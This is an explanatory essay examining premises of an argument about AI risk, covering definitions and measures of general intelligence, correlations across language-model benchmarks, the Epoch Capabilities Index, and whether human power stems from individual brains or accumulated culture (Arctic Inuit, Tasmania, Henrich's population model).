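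Such a learner needs to start with some assumptions. Chollet thinks people are born with several, including that objects do not suddenly vanish and that some things are agents with goals. He regards these assumptions as the source of people's ability to learn, not a restriction on it.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This argument doesn't follow from the theorems, and it assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. They accept that this assumption is sometimes false, since training a model on several tasks can improve its performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, and can harm it when the tasks compete for the model's capacity. Whether a generalist wastes energy therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common.

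### Two ways to measure generality

The "universal intelligence" that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with the general kind has a mathematical definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

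- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is one example, with a reward for winning.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
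- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one of 20 bits about 1 in a million. An agent therefore gains as much from half the possible reward in the 10-bit environment as from perfect scores in 512 environments of 20 bits.

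Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. On an IQ test, 10 counts as correct because it follows the simpler rule.

The weighting also avoids the no-free-lunch result. A very short program can produce a row of a thousand zeros, but not most rows of a thousand digits. A machine that predicts that simple patterns will continue will therefore do better on average than one that predicts they will break.

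Deep Blue, the chess program, scores very low because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment, which has little weight, and badly in nearly all the others.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The measure also depends on the choice of reference computer. Changing the computer alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable machine, but a change of 20 bits would multiply or divide an environment's weight by about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification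 for the formula.

The measure supports LeCun in that humans must score below the maximum, which belongs to a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. But it gives every agent a score, and one agent can be far more general than another without being close to the maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss the definition as infeasible because no finite system can be strong in all computable environments. That is a good reason not to make the maximum an engineering target, but the measure can still be useful for comparing agents that fall short of it.

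Chollet prefers to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. He argues that developers can produce skill at any known task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. A program could master a video game by storing actions for a dense sample of possible situations and using the action stored for the nearest one. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that apply to many other tasks, so skill at chess is evidence of those broader abilities in a person but not in a program.

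In his formal set-up, a system practises a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen copy of what it has learned, which then faces new situations. The measure of intelligence takes into account how well the program does, how much the system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the new situations differed from those in practice. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) summarises the idea as a ratio, the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it. If two systems with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at a game, one after 100 practice games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much more intelligent.

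Someone also has to decide which tasks count towards this measure. Chollet accepts that the choice is subjective and chooses tasks relevant to humans. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. If researchers tested people at running, swimming and sit-ups, the scores would correlate, and a physical g factor would appear. Even the fittest person would still be helpless on the surface of Venus. Yet human bodies, which evolved on the savanna, can also climb Everest and swim across lakes.

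Chollet thinks the human mind is both limited and adaptable. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers or to reason about shapes in four dimensions. They are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest. They can also learn linear algebra and the piano, neither of which evolution selected for. Chollet calls human abilities general "only in a limited sense". This description is reasonable, and it supports LeCun's point about specialisation without contradicting the comparative claim in premise 2. However, Chollet's evidence for human breadth consists of examples rather than scores on his measure.

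### Whether different tasks share the same underlying work

Neither definition explains why one system would be good at many tasks. People who treat general intelligence as central argue that tasks that look different often require much the same mental work.

Humans are better than other primates at sailing ships, forging iron and fighting with spears, although evolution did not prepare them for each skill separately. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would have thought these skills unrelated, since knowing about ships doesn't help with forging iron. But if they had nothing in common, it would be a strange coincidence that humans are better at all three. A deliberately simplified explanation is that each skill requires people to assemble long plans from smaller practised actions and to correct their movements as they make them. A brain that improved at these two things would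 improve at all three skills.

Tasks vary widely in how much they share. An AI that can drive a blue car needs almost nothing more to drive a red one, because steering, braking and watching the road are the same for both. Its designers would have to add something to prevent it from driving red cars. At the other extreme, a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly without any deep ability. Superhuman play at Go did not require general AI either, though some people had seriously predicted that it would. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players, but it planned only within the legal moves of the game. It could not have planned to tire its opponent by telephoning him in the middle of the night.

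The harder cases are pairs such as engineering and persuasion. If both draw mostly on the same abilities, an AI that becomes superhuman at engineering may be close to becoming superhuman at manipulation, even without training for it. Otherwise, developers could build an AI that is superhuman only at engineering. Premise 2 therefore affects risk estimates apart from the question of how capable AI will become overall.

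Supporters of the idea that intelligence is general also think people tend to underestimate how much tasks have in common, because they can see the differences between a ship and an anvil but not the similar brain processing involved in making them. Learning more neuroscience would probably reveal more similarities, so people should already expect more than they can see.

The history of AI gives some reason to think that intelligence is a collection of narrow skills. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, notes that programs mastered chess without understanding and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence. Researchers had thought such tasks required a broad ability, but then found narrow ways to do them.

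The post also uses a simple model to show how a specialised AI could be more powerful than a balanced one that takes the same effort to build. Suppose an AI has separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. A balanced AI that scores 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000. A specialised AI that scores 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, even though multiplying the scores penalises any weakness. The example shows that this outcome is conceivable, but the post presents no evidence that real abilities take effort to build in these proportions.

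In the comments, Wei Dai asked why, if specialists are so much more effective, evolution has not already filled every niche with them. Humans specialise in hundreds or thousands of domains, such as chemical engineering and programming, that no species evolved to fill. But humans created most of these domains very recently, and no animal could have evolved to do chemical engineering before chemical plants existed. People also learn such trades mostly from one another, so their common basis might be humans' early lead in social learning.

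### General factors in AI models

The 2014 post also observed that AI had made very little progress towards generality. This is no longer true, since a single language model can now write programs, solve mathematics problems and answer questions about biology. Researchers have applied the method that produced g to test whether one factor underlies these abilities.

Some researchers analyse AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, the way psychologists analyse people's scores on mental tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates, and find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first principal component, and factor analysis gives a similar result by a slightly different method. If the component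 "explains" 75% of the variance, a single number for each model can reproduce three-quarters of the differences in standardised scores, though the component need not cause any of them.

Until a few years ago, there were too few capable language models to measure how strongly their scores on different tasks correlate. Burnell and colleagues were among the first to try, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between tasks across their 29 models was 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.73, with a general factor accounting for about 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM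 Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

These figures are higher than the roughly 40% typical for people. One reason could be that models improved on all major benchmarks between 2019 and 2025. A table that mixes old and new models will therefore show strong correlations even if the abilities are otherwise unrelated.

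Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. For the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, coding and two kinds of mathematics, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. Krakauer then compared each model's score with the score its release date predicted. The average correlation between these differences was 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. A model that is better at coding than its release date predicts therefore tends to be better at science too.

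This is better evidence than the raw figure, but it doesn't account for the computing power and data that went into each model. Two companies can release models in the same month after spending very different sums. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored higher on the general factor, though each increase in size brought a smaller gain.

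The factor has the same limit as g because it reflects only differences between the models in the sample, such as scale. A larger model might have room for more coding skills and more facts about biology without any connection between them. A method of reasoning that every model used equally well would not show up in the factor.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has recently weakened as developers have begun to specialise. The first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm the change. The single factor found among 156 models makes a general collapse look unlikely.

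He also sees a sign of specialised skills beneath the general factor, because the correlations between benchmarks are mostly negative once he subtracts it, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces much of this negative correlation. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so after he subtracts it, each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model above zero on some benchmarks must be below zero on others. If the remaining scores vary about equally, the average correlation has to be about −0.25 even if no developer has specialised in anything.

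Competition mathematics remains positively correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). Both pairs are also among the most strongly correlated after Krakauer removes the effect of release date, which suggests that some tasks have more in common than others.

### How the Epoch index reduces a model to one number

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes one number for each model in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models over several years is difficult because benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models once they all score close to 100%. Researchers then move on to a harder benchmark that nobody ran on the older models.

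Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, on the same scale. The technique comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who answered different questions. In a common version of it, the expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

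where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 10 points above it should score 73%, and one 20 points above it 88%.

A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. If an old model was tested on benchmarks X and Y, and a new one on Y and Z, their scores on Y make them comparable, and a chain of such overlaps can link models that have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues do not have to assume anything about how fast capability grows over time.

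Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch has to choose a scale for its index, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. A 20-point gap is therefore the gap between those two models, and doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The index uses benchmarks in coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions to reach a goal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with time horizons, which measure a model's capability by the length of task it can complete, in human working time. The index can combine many more benchmarks, but its numbers are harder to interpret.

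The index isn't evidence for premise 2, because the method gives each model a single capability score whether or not its abilities are related. That score is a useful summary because results on different benchmarks are strongly correlated.

### Strange intelligence

A single number can work well for comparing models with each other but mislead when used to compare models with people. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a coding test, and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of handling objects. The scores correlate perfectly, so one factor ranks the models without losing any information. A person who scores 50 on the first test and 90 on the second fits nowhere in this ranking, because she is worse than two of the models at coding and far better than all of them at handling objects.

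Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to have an uneven profile of abilities. They call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and AI's "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make, sometimes within the same domain. They think this will probably continue as AI improves, because AI has a different architecture from humans and did not evolve. They therefore reject the idea that AI progresses along one line from narrow AI to human level and then to superintelligence. They also discuss a "savant" picture of AI's future, in which an AI could be superhuman at some things and poor at others.

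Like Chollet, they regard general intelligence as a matter of degree, but they think it has a vast number of dimensions. Someone could list every type of task, give each a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but other weights that were just as plausible could give a very different number.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no single weighting of abilities is correct, but some comparisons come out the same under almost any weighting. They themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is similar if we count how many new domains each species can learn. The weights also hardly matter for Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because it requires an AI to be far better than people in virtually every domain.

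Odd mistakes are weaker evidence against an AI's intelligence than they seem. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will label it as something else. Critics have concluded that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs respond consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. People also reliably misjudge optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

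A high score on one test shows little about what else an AI can do. IQ scores may correlate with a wider set of abilities in people, but that correlation need not hold for machines. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel gave everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as examples of what was still hard for AI systems. Such examples can go out of date quickly, but their argument that AI abilities are uneven doesn't depend on any particular one.

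An AI could be as general as premise 2 requires, able to learn more kinds of thing than any person, and still have weaknesses that no person has. Whether these would limit its power depends on what they are. Being unable to stick to a plan for more than a day would limit it a great deal, even if it performed brilliantly within each day, whereas being very bad at folding shirts would hardly matter.

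## Whether human power comes from individual brains or accumulated culture

Premise 3 of the species-level argument is that general intelligence is the source of human power over other species. Some anthropologists think the main source is cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique that grow over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but they doubt that this is enough to explain how humans came to live in almost every land habitat on Earth.

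### What people fail to work out alone

Boyd and colleagues' main example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Netsilik Inuit have lived there for almost a thousand years. Inuit in this region made winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat in them with a moss wick. They had no springy wood, so they made short bows from driftwood, horn and antler and lashed a web of sinew to the back, where a bent bow stretches and is likely to break. Boyd and colleagues think their readers could not work all this out for themselves.

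In 1846, ice trapped the two ships of the British explorer Sir John Franklin off King William Island. He had an experienced crew, a large library and food for three years. When the food ran short, the men tried to walk out, and all died. Boyd, in *Culture*, puts the number of dead at 129 and notes that the region is rich in animals. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

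Franklin's men were not a fair test of what a healthy mind can do, since they had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning from their tinned food. Boyd and colleagues say many stranded explorers met similar fates, but they don't say how many survived on their own.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed the group's older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found people without kayaks, bows or fish spears. The Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou, and they caught few fish, though the local streams were full of them. They remembered the lost tools, but for about 40 years they could not work out how to make them, and their population fell. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived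 with the tools, and the group adopted them at once.

People also use techniques that work for reasons they don't know. Fijian women avoid certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces poisoning, but they give other explanations for the taboos. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy every step an adult takes, even the ones that look pointless. Chimpanzees mostly skip those steps, which is more efficient with a simple box. But someone learning to detoxify a plant or waterproof a boot may not know which steps matter, so copying everything is safer.

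Boyd and colleagues point to evolutionary models in which copying does a species no good if its only benefit is to save individuals the effort of learning for themselves. While copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy someone who worked out the right behaviour, so they do well and multiply. As they multiply, more of them copy other copiers, so their information is further removed from its original source. When the environment changes, they carry on with behaviour that no longer works. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than those who learn for themselves, and the population is then on average as well off as if nobody copied.

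Culture raises average fitness only if it makes the population better at producing useful knowledge. It can do this by letting people work things out when that is easy and copy when it is hard. People can also improve a reasonably good bow, which is much easier than designing one from nothing, and pass the improvements on. And if they copy whoever is most successful, good techniques can spread and combine without anyone understanding them.

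### Reasoning as the human advantage

The rival account gives a larger role to reasoning. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", and the psychologist Steven Pinker developed the idea in 2010. Pinker, in *The cognitive niche*, starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism. Prey evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences, all over many generations. Humans can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within one lifetime, while the organisms they eat can respond only by evolving. Pinker considers this a tremendous advantage, and adds that prehistoric humans probably drove many large species extinct when they first entered an ecosystem.

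Pinker quotes an anthropologist's description of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who were smoking an armadillo out of its burrow. They knew which burrows were in use from the insects around the entrance, and they knew that old termite nests burn slowly with thick smoke. After they had dug several holes and missed the animal, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the surface for the sound. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo on the first try. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

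The two accounts overlap. Pinker's niche includes language and cooperation between unrelated people, and he thinks that know-how, language and cooperation evolved together because each makes the others more valuable. He also cites data showing that hunter-gatherer men do not produce as much food as they eat until they are 18, and that their production peaks at 32. Either account could explain this long apprenticeship. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) likewise begins with an ape ancestor that was already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on culture.

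The two accounts still differ on how techniques arise. In Pinker's account, someone usually understands why a tool works, and others learn it from that person. In the cultural account, small changes accumulate into a tool that none of its users fully understands. The armadillo hunt fits Pinker's account. The Polar Inuit's loss of kayaks fits the cultural account better, since people who understood how a kayak works should have been able to build another.

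### How copying can build or lose a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled how a population's size might affect what it knows. Suppose that *N* people each have some skill at making fishing nets, and that everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most copies are worse than the original, and the most common result falls short by α. Results vary, with a spread measured by β, so a few learners do better than their teacher through luck, a useful mistake or an experiment.

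Henrich uses a Gumbel distribution for these results, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Call the most common level of skill in the present generation *m*, and let ε be Euler's constant, about 0.577. The calculation then has three parts:

- The present generation's average skill is *m* + βε.
- The best of its *N* members can be expected to have a skill of *m* + β(ε + ln *N*), because a larger group usually has a better best member.
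- Learners who copy that person end up with an average of *m* + β(ε + ln *N*) − α + βε.

Subtracting the first average from the last gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Losses in copying lower the average skill, while copying the best of *N* people raises it. Skill grows only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − ε). The group needs about 616 people when α is seven times β, and about 227 when α is six times β. A group of 300 would therefore lose the harder skill but keep improving the easier one.

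In the model, if learners vary more in what they make of the same lesson, β is larger and skill grows faster, because the next generation copies only the best result.

Each additional person helps less than the last. Doubling the population adds 0.69β to the change per generation, whether it goes from 500 to 1,000 or from one million to two million. By contrast, cutting the ratio of α to β by one-seventh, from seven to six, lowers the number of people required by almost two-thirds.

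In the model, individual intelligence affects α and β, which depend on both how hard a skill is and how people learn. Someone who understands why a net holds together can correct mistakes in copying it, which makes α smaller. Henrich allows that for very simple skills, people's own experience might make the typical learner better than the teacher, in which case the skill would improve even in a tiny group. Better learning and a larger population can each make up for a lack of the other, so the model gives no reason to treat either brains or culture as the only source of human power.

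In a 2016 paper, *Innovation in the collective brain*, Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich argued more broadly that a society's inventiveness depends on how many minds are in contact, how faithfully people pass on what they know, and how much variation they introduce. These correspond roughly to *N*, α and β. In their view, inventions come mostly from lucky accidents, recombinations and small improvements, and seldom from a lone genius.

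Henrich's model is a simplification. When he published it, nobody had measured α or β for real crafts, though he hoped experimental archaeologists would. He also assumed that learners can always identify the most skilled person. Many might copy a parent instead, but he showed that this would only slow the process. If four-fifths of learning comes from parents, skills grow or decay at a fifth of the speed, and the population at which growth turns into decay stays the same.

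### The disputed case of Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds of others, including boomerangs, sewn canoes and nets.

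At least some of the difference seems to come from technology that was lost on the island. People in Tasmania were making bone tools 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear from the record. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

Henrich estimates that there were between 800 and 1,000 learners, after leaving out children and old people and allowing for the division of crafts between men and women. He explains the pattern by a fall in the number of learners, *N*, when contact with the mainland ended. If *N* fell from 4,000 to 1,000 and β is 1, a hard skill with an α of 8 would go from gaining 0.87 per generation to losing 0.52. An easier skill with an α of 5 would keep improving, though its gain would fall from 3.87 to 2.48. That would explain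 why stone tools improved while bone tools vanished. Henrich assumes throughout that all human groups have the same mental abilities.

Archaeologists disagree about how much the Tasmanians lost. Fish bones disappear from the island's sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans reported that the idea of eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. But the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case the Tasmanians might never have fished. Henrich answers that his argument doesn't depend on fishing, and that it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool island had never taken it up.

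In 2006, the anthropologist Dwight Read objected more broadly, arguing that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools follows the risks of their environment and that Tasmania's toolkit was adequate there. Henrich disputed the criticism in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). In the 2004 paper, he had already compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, a colder archipelago where people also lived on seals, shellfish, birds and land animals. The Fuegians made bows, nets, harpoons and sewn canoes, and their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. If Tasmania's climate had made such things useless, they should have been useless in Tierra del Fuego too.

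This comparison is good evidence against a purely environmental explanation, but weaker evidence for the effect of population size. Henrich says there were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, but in his model, doubling the population has only a modest effect. The Fuegians' contact with larger groups to the north would then have to explain most of the difference between the two peoples, and that contact is much harder to measure.

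### Other tests of population size

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool. Tonga, with 17,500, had 55, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across the ten societies, the number of kinds of tool correlates with the logarithm of population at about 0.86. Without Hawaii, the correlation falls to about 0.68, which is still substantial but rests on only nine cases. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had only 19 kinds of tool, while Tikopia, with 1,500, had 22.

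A correlation also doesn't show which way the effect runs. People with better fishing tools can feed more children, so good technology might produce large populations.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the group size. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players earned points by making a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net, and could learn from what others in their group had made. Larger groups lost less of what they started with, improved their designs more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

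Muthukrishna and colleagues (2013) set up chains of ten generations of learners who had to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. Learners could study the work and advice of either one person or five people from the previous generation. By the end, the least skilled person in the five-teacher condition was better than the most skilled in the one-teacher condition. In a second experiment, people passed on climbing knots, and skill declined in both conditions, but less with five teachers.

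These experiments show that groups of similar people can end up with very different abilities because of how many others they learn from. How much population size mattered in prehistory remains unclear from them, because going from one teacher to five differs greatly from going from 1,000 learners to 4,000, and an afternoon with image-editing software is a poor model of years spent learning to build canoes.

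Krist Vaesen and colleagues published the most thorough criticism in 2016. They argued that the models link population to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the predictions conflict with evidence from archaeology and living peoples. For example, studies of hunter-gatherers have tended to find that toolkits vary with the environment rather than with population. Vaesen and colleagues concluded that archaeologists should have little confidence in population size as an explanation for past cultural changes, and should look for another.

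Their criticism concerns the importance of population size, *N*, and much of the cultural account does not depend on *N*. The Polar Inuit could not rebuild a kayak from memory, and Amundsen needed the Netsilik to teach him, whether or not population size makes much difference. The evidence that people depend heavily on accumulated knowledge is considerably better than the evidence for any formula about how fast it accumulates.

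### Why critics think a clever machine would not be powerful

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet used the cultural account to challenge forecasts of runaway AI progress. He argued that intelligence always belongs to a wider system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. He cited reports of children who grew up in the wild and could no longer learn language or human behaviour when they returned. On this view, making one artificial brain cleverer would improve only a small part of the system that solves problems.

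Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made a similar point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might spend much of her day getting water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly from that of other people over thousands of years. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers. Grace concluded that an AI could surpass one human mind without matching what makes humanity powerful.

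*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) names the two things that Grace separates. It uses "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems using technology and other resources. Alice has more intelligence than Bob but far less techne.

David Chapman writes in his online book *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. They began to accumulate powerful technologies only a few thousand years ago, he argues, apparently because of cultural evolution and not because people had become cleverer. He thinks the same is almost certainly true of the industrial revolution. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich similarly observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of some animals with limited minds.

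Chapman's dates are too late. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed or built cities. The extinctions of large animals that Pinker cites also belong to this period. No chimpanzee population has done anything comparable. But even these earlier dates leave a long delay, because *Homo sapiens* is around 200,000 years old and the great expansion out of Africa began only 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. If modern brains were enough for dominance, that expansion should have come sooner.

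*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose author calls it "underinformed musings", compares chimpanzees with the less intelligent animals around them. Chimpanzees do not control the lives of lions and leopards, which quite often kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area dominates the others. Humans would then be the only clear case, and the post suggests that they have crossed some qualitative divide. A machine somewhat cleverer than people might not have crossed the next divide, if there is one.

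The comparison with leopards is a problem for a simple version of premise 3, in which more intelligence always means more power. It is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's version, because he uses "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from chimpanzees. His definition leaves open what that is, and the ability to accumulate culture is one of the better candidates.

### Why chimpanzees cannot use human culture

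In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky compares children raised without human company to children raised in darkness, who do not develop normal sight, though nobody concludes that vision is stored in the environment. A species' genes come to rely on whatever is always present as it evolves. Human children have always grown up among people, so their brains may need company to develop without getting most of their abilities from it. Even if evolution could not build the missing part into the brain, engineers might, since people build skyscrapers and cars although evolution never produced steel bones or wheels.

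This is a good answer to the argument from feral children, but it doesn't address the Polar Inuit. They were adults whose brains had developed with normal social contact, and they still could not replace what the epidemic had destroyed.

For that kind of knowledge, Yudkowsky's more relevant example is Go. Human masters depend on a large collection of recorded games and on stronger players who teach them, and he thinks even the most talented person starting from nothing could not beat a low-ranked professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from recorded human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days, without using those records. Yudkowsky asks why the rest of human knowledge should be different, given that civilisation also taught itself.

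Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero could test moves quickly and easily, but to test a new boot, someone has to wear it through a winter. Boyd and colleagues describe a West Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, who began looking in 1824 for a way to keep a kayak steady enough to shoot from. His trailing line failed, and his rudder was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters made worse copies and hid them under the waterline out of embarrassment, which happened to work. The modern keel took another 50 years of small changes. A better mind might have skipped many of those steps, particularly if it knew some physics. But the hunters' knowledge came from experience with water, ice and guns, and an AI could gain it through self-play only if someone had already built an accurate simulation.

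Yudkowsky also doubts that the word "individual" matters. In the MIRI reply, he argues that a hundred AI agents coherently pursuing a goal together are, for practical purposes, the same as one. Grace's comparison does not rule this out, but it implies that such a group would have to match the abilities of organised people, not just those of one person.

The strongest support for premise 3 comes from researchers who emphasize culture. Boyd and colleagues write that "chimpanzees cannot be socialized to become humans", despite earnest efforts. Something in the human brain allows people to acquire culture, and it may be quite specific, such as toddlers' early advantage over apes in learning from others. But a person raised by chimpanzees would have little more influence on the world than chimpanzees do. Human power requires both the brain and the culture, so it makes little sense to ask what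 share each provides.

A good deal of individual intelligence may also have had to evolve before culture could take off. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* asks whether other species lack even the beginnings of cumulative culture because evolution happened to miss a useful change, or because culture is not much use to an animal until it is close to human ability in other ways. The second explanation would mean that intelligence had to come first.

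Premise 3 is therefore right that individual intelligence is necessary, but wrong if it means that a human-sized advantage in it is enough for human-sized power. How much this weakens the case about AI depends on whether machines would have to build their own culture. Language models don't start where Alice did, because their developers train them on a huge amount of human writing. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suspects that someone with a modern model's code and computing power in 1950 could have done little with them, since there was no internet to train on. If that is right, today's AI depends on human culture as much as people do, and already has a great deal of it. Much of what it lacks has never been written down, such as how a good seam feels to the person sewing it.

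## What human evolution suggests about the pace of AI progress

Premise 4 of the species-level argument is that machines could exceed humans by roughly as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. One argument for it is that a fairly small biological change seems to have produced the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages split only several million years ago, and their brains still have much the same anatomy, but only humans have been to the Moon. A modest advance in AI might then quickly have similarly large effects.

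### Returns on bigger and better brains

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) works this argument out in detail. It starts from a 1965 suggestion by the statistician I. J. Good that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, which could design better ones still. The speed of this process would depend on how much a mind gains from the effort it puts into improving minds. If every improvement takes ten times as much effort as the one before, progress soon stalls.

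Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominid brains, those of humans and their extinct relatives, that better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, made extra brain tissue more valuable than before, and that extra thinking continued to bring enough benefit to justify the energy it used. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, natural selection should favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

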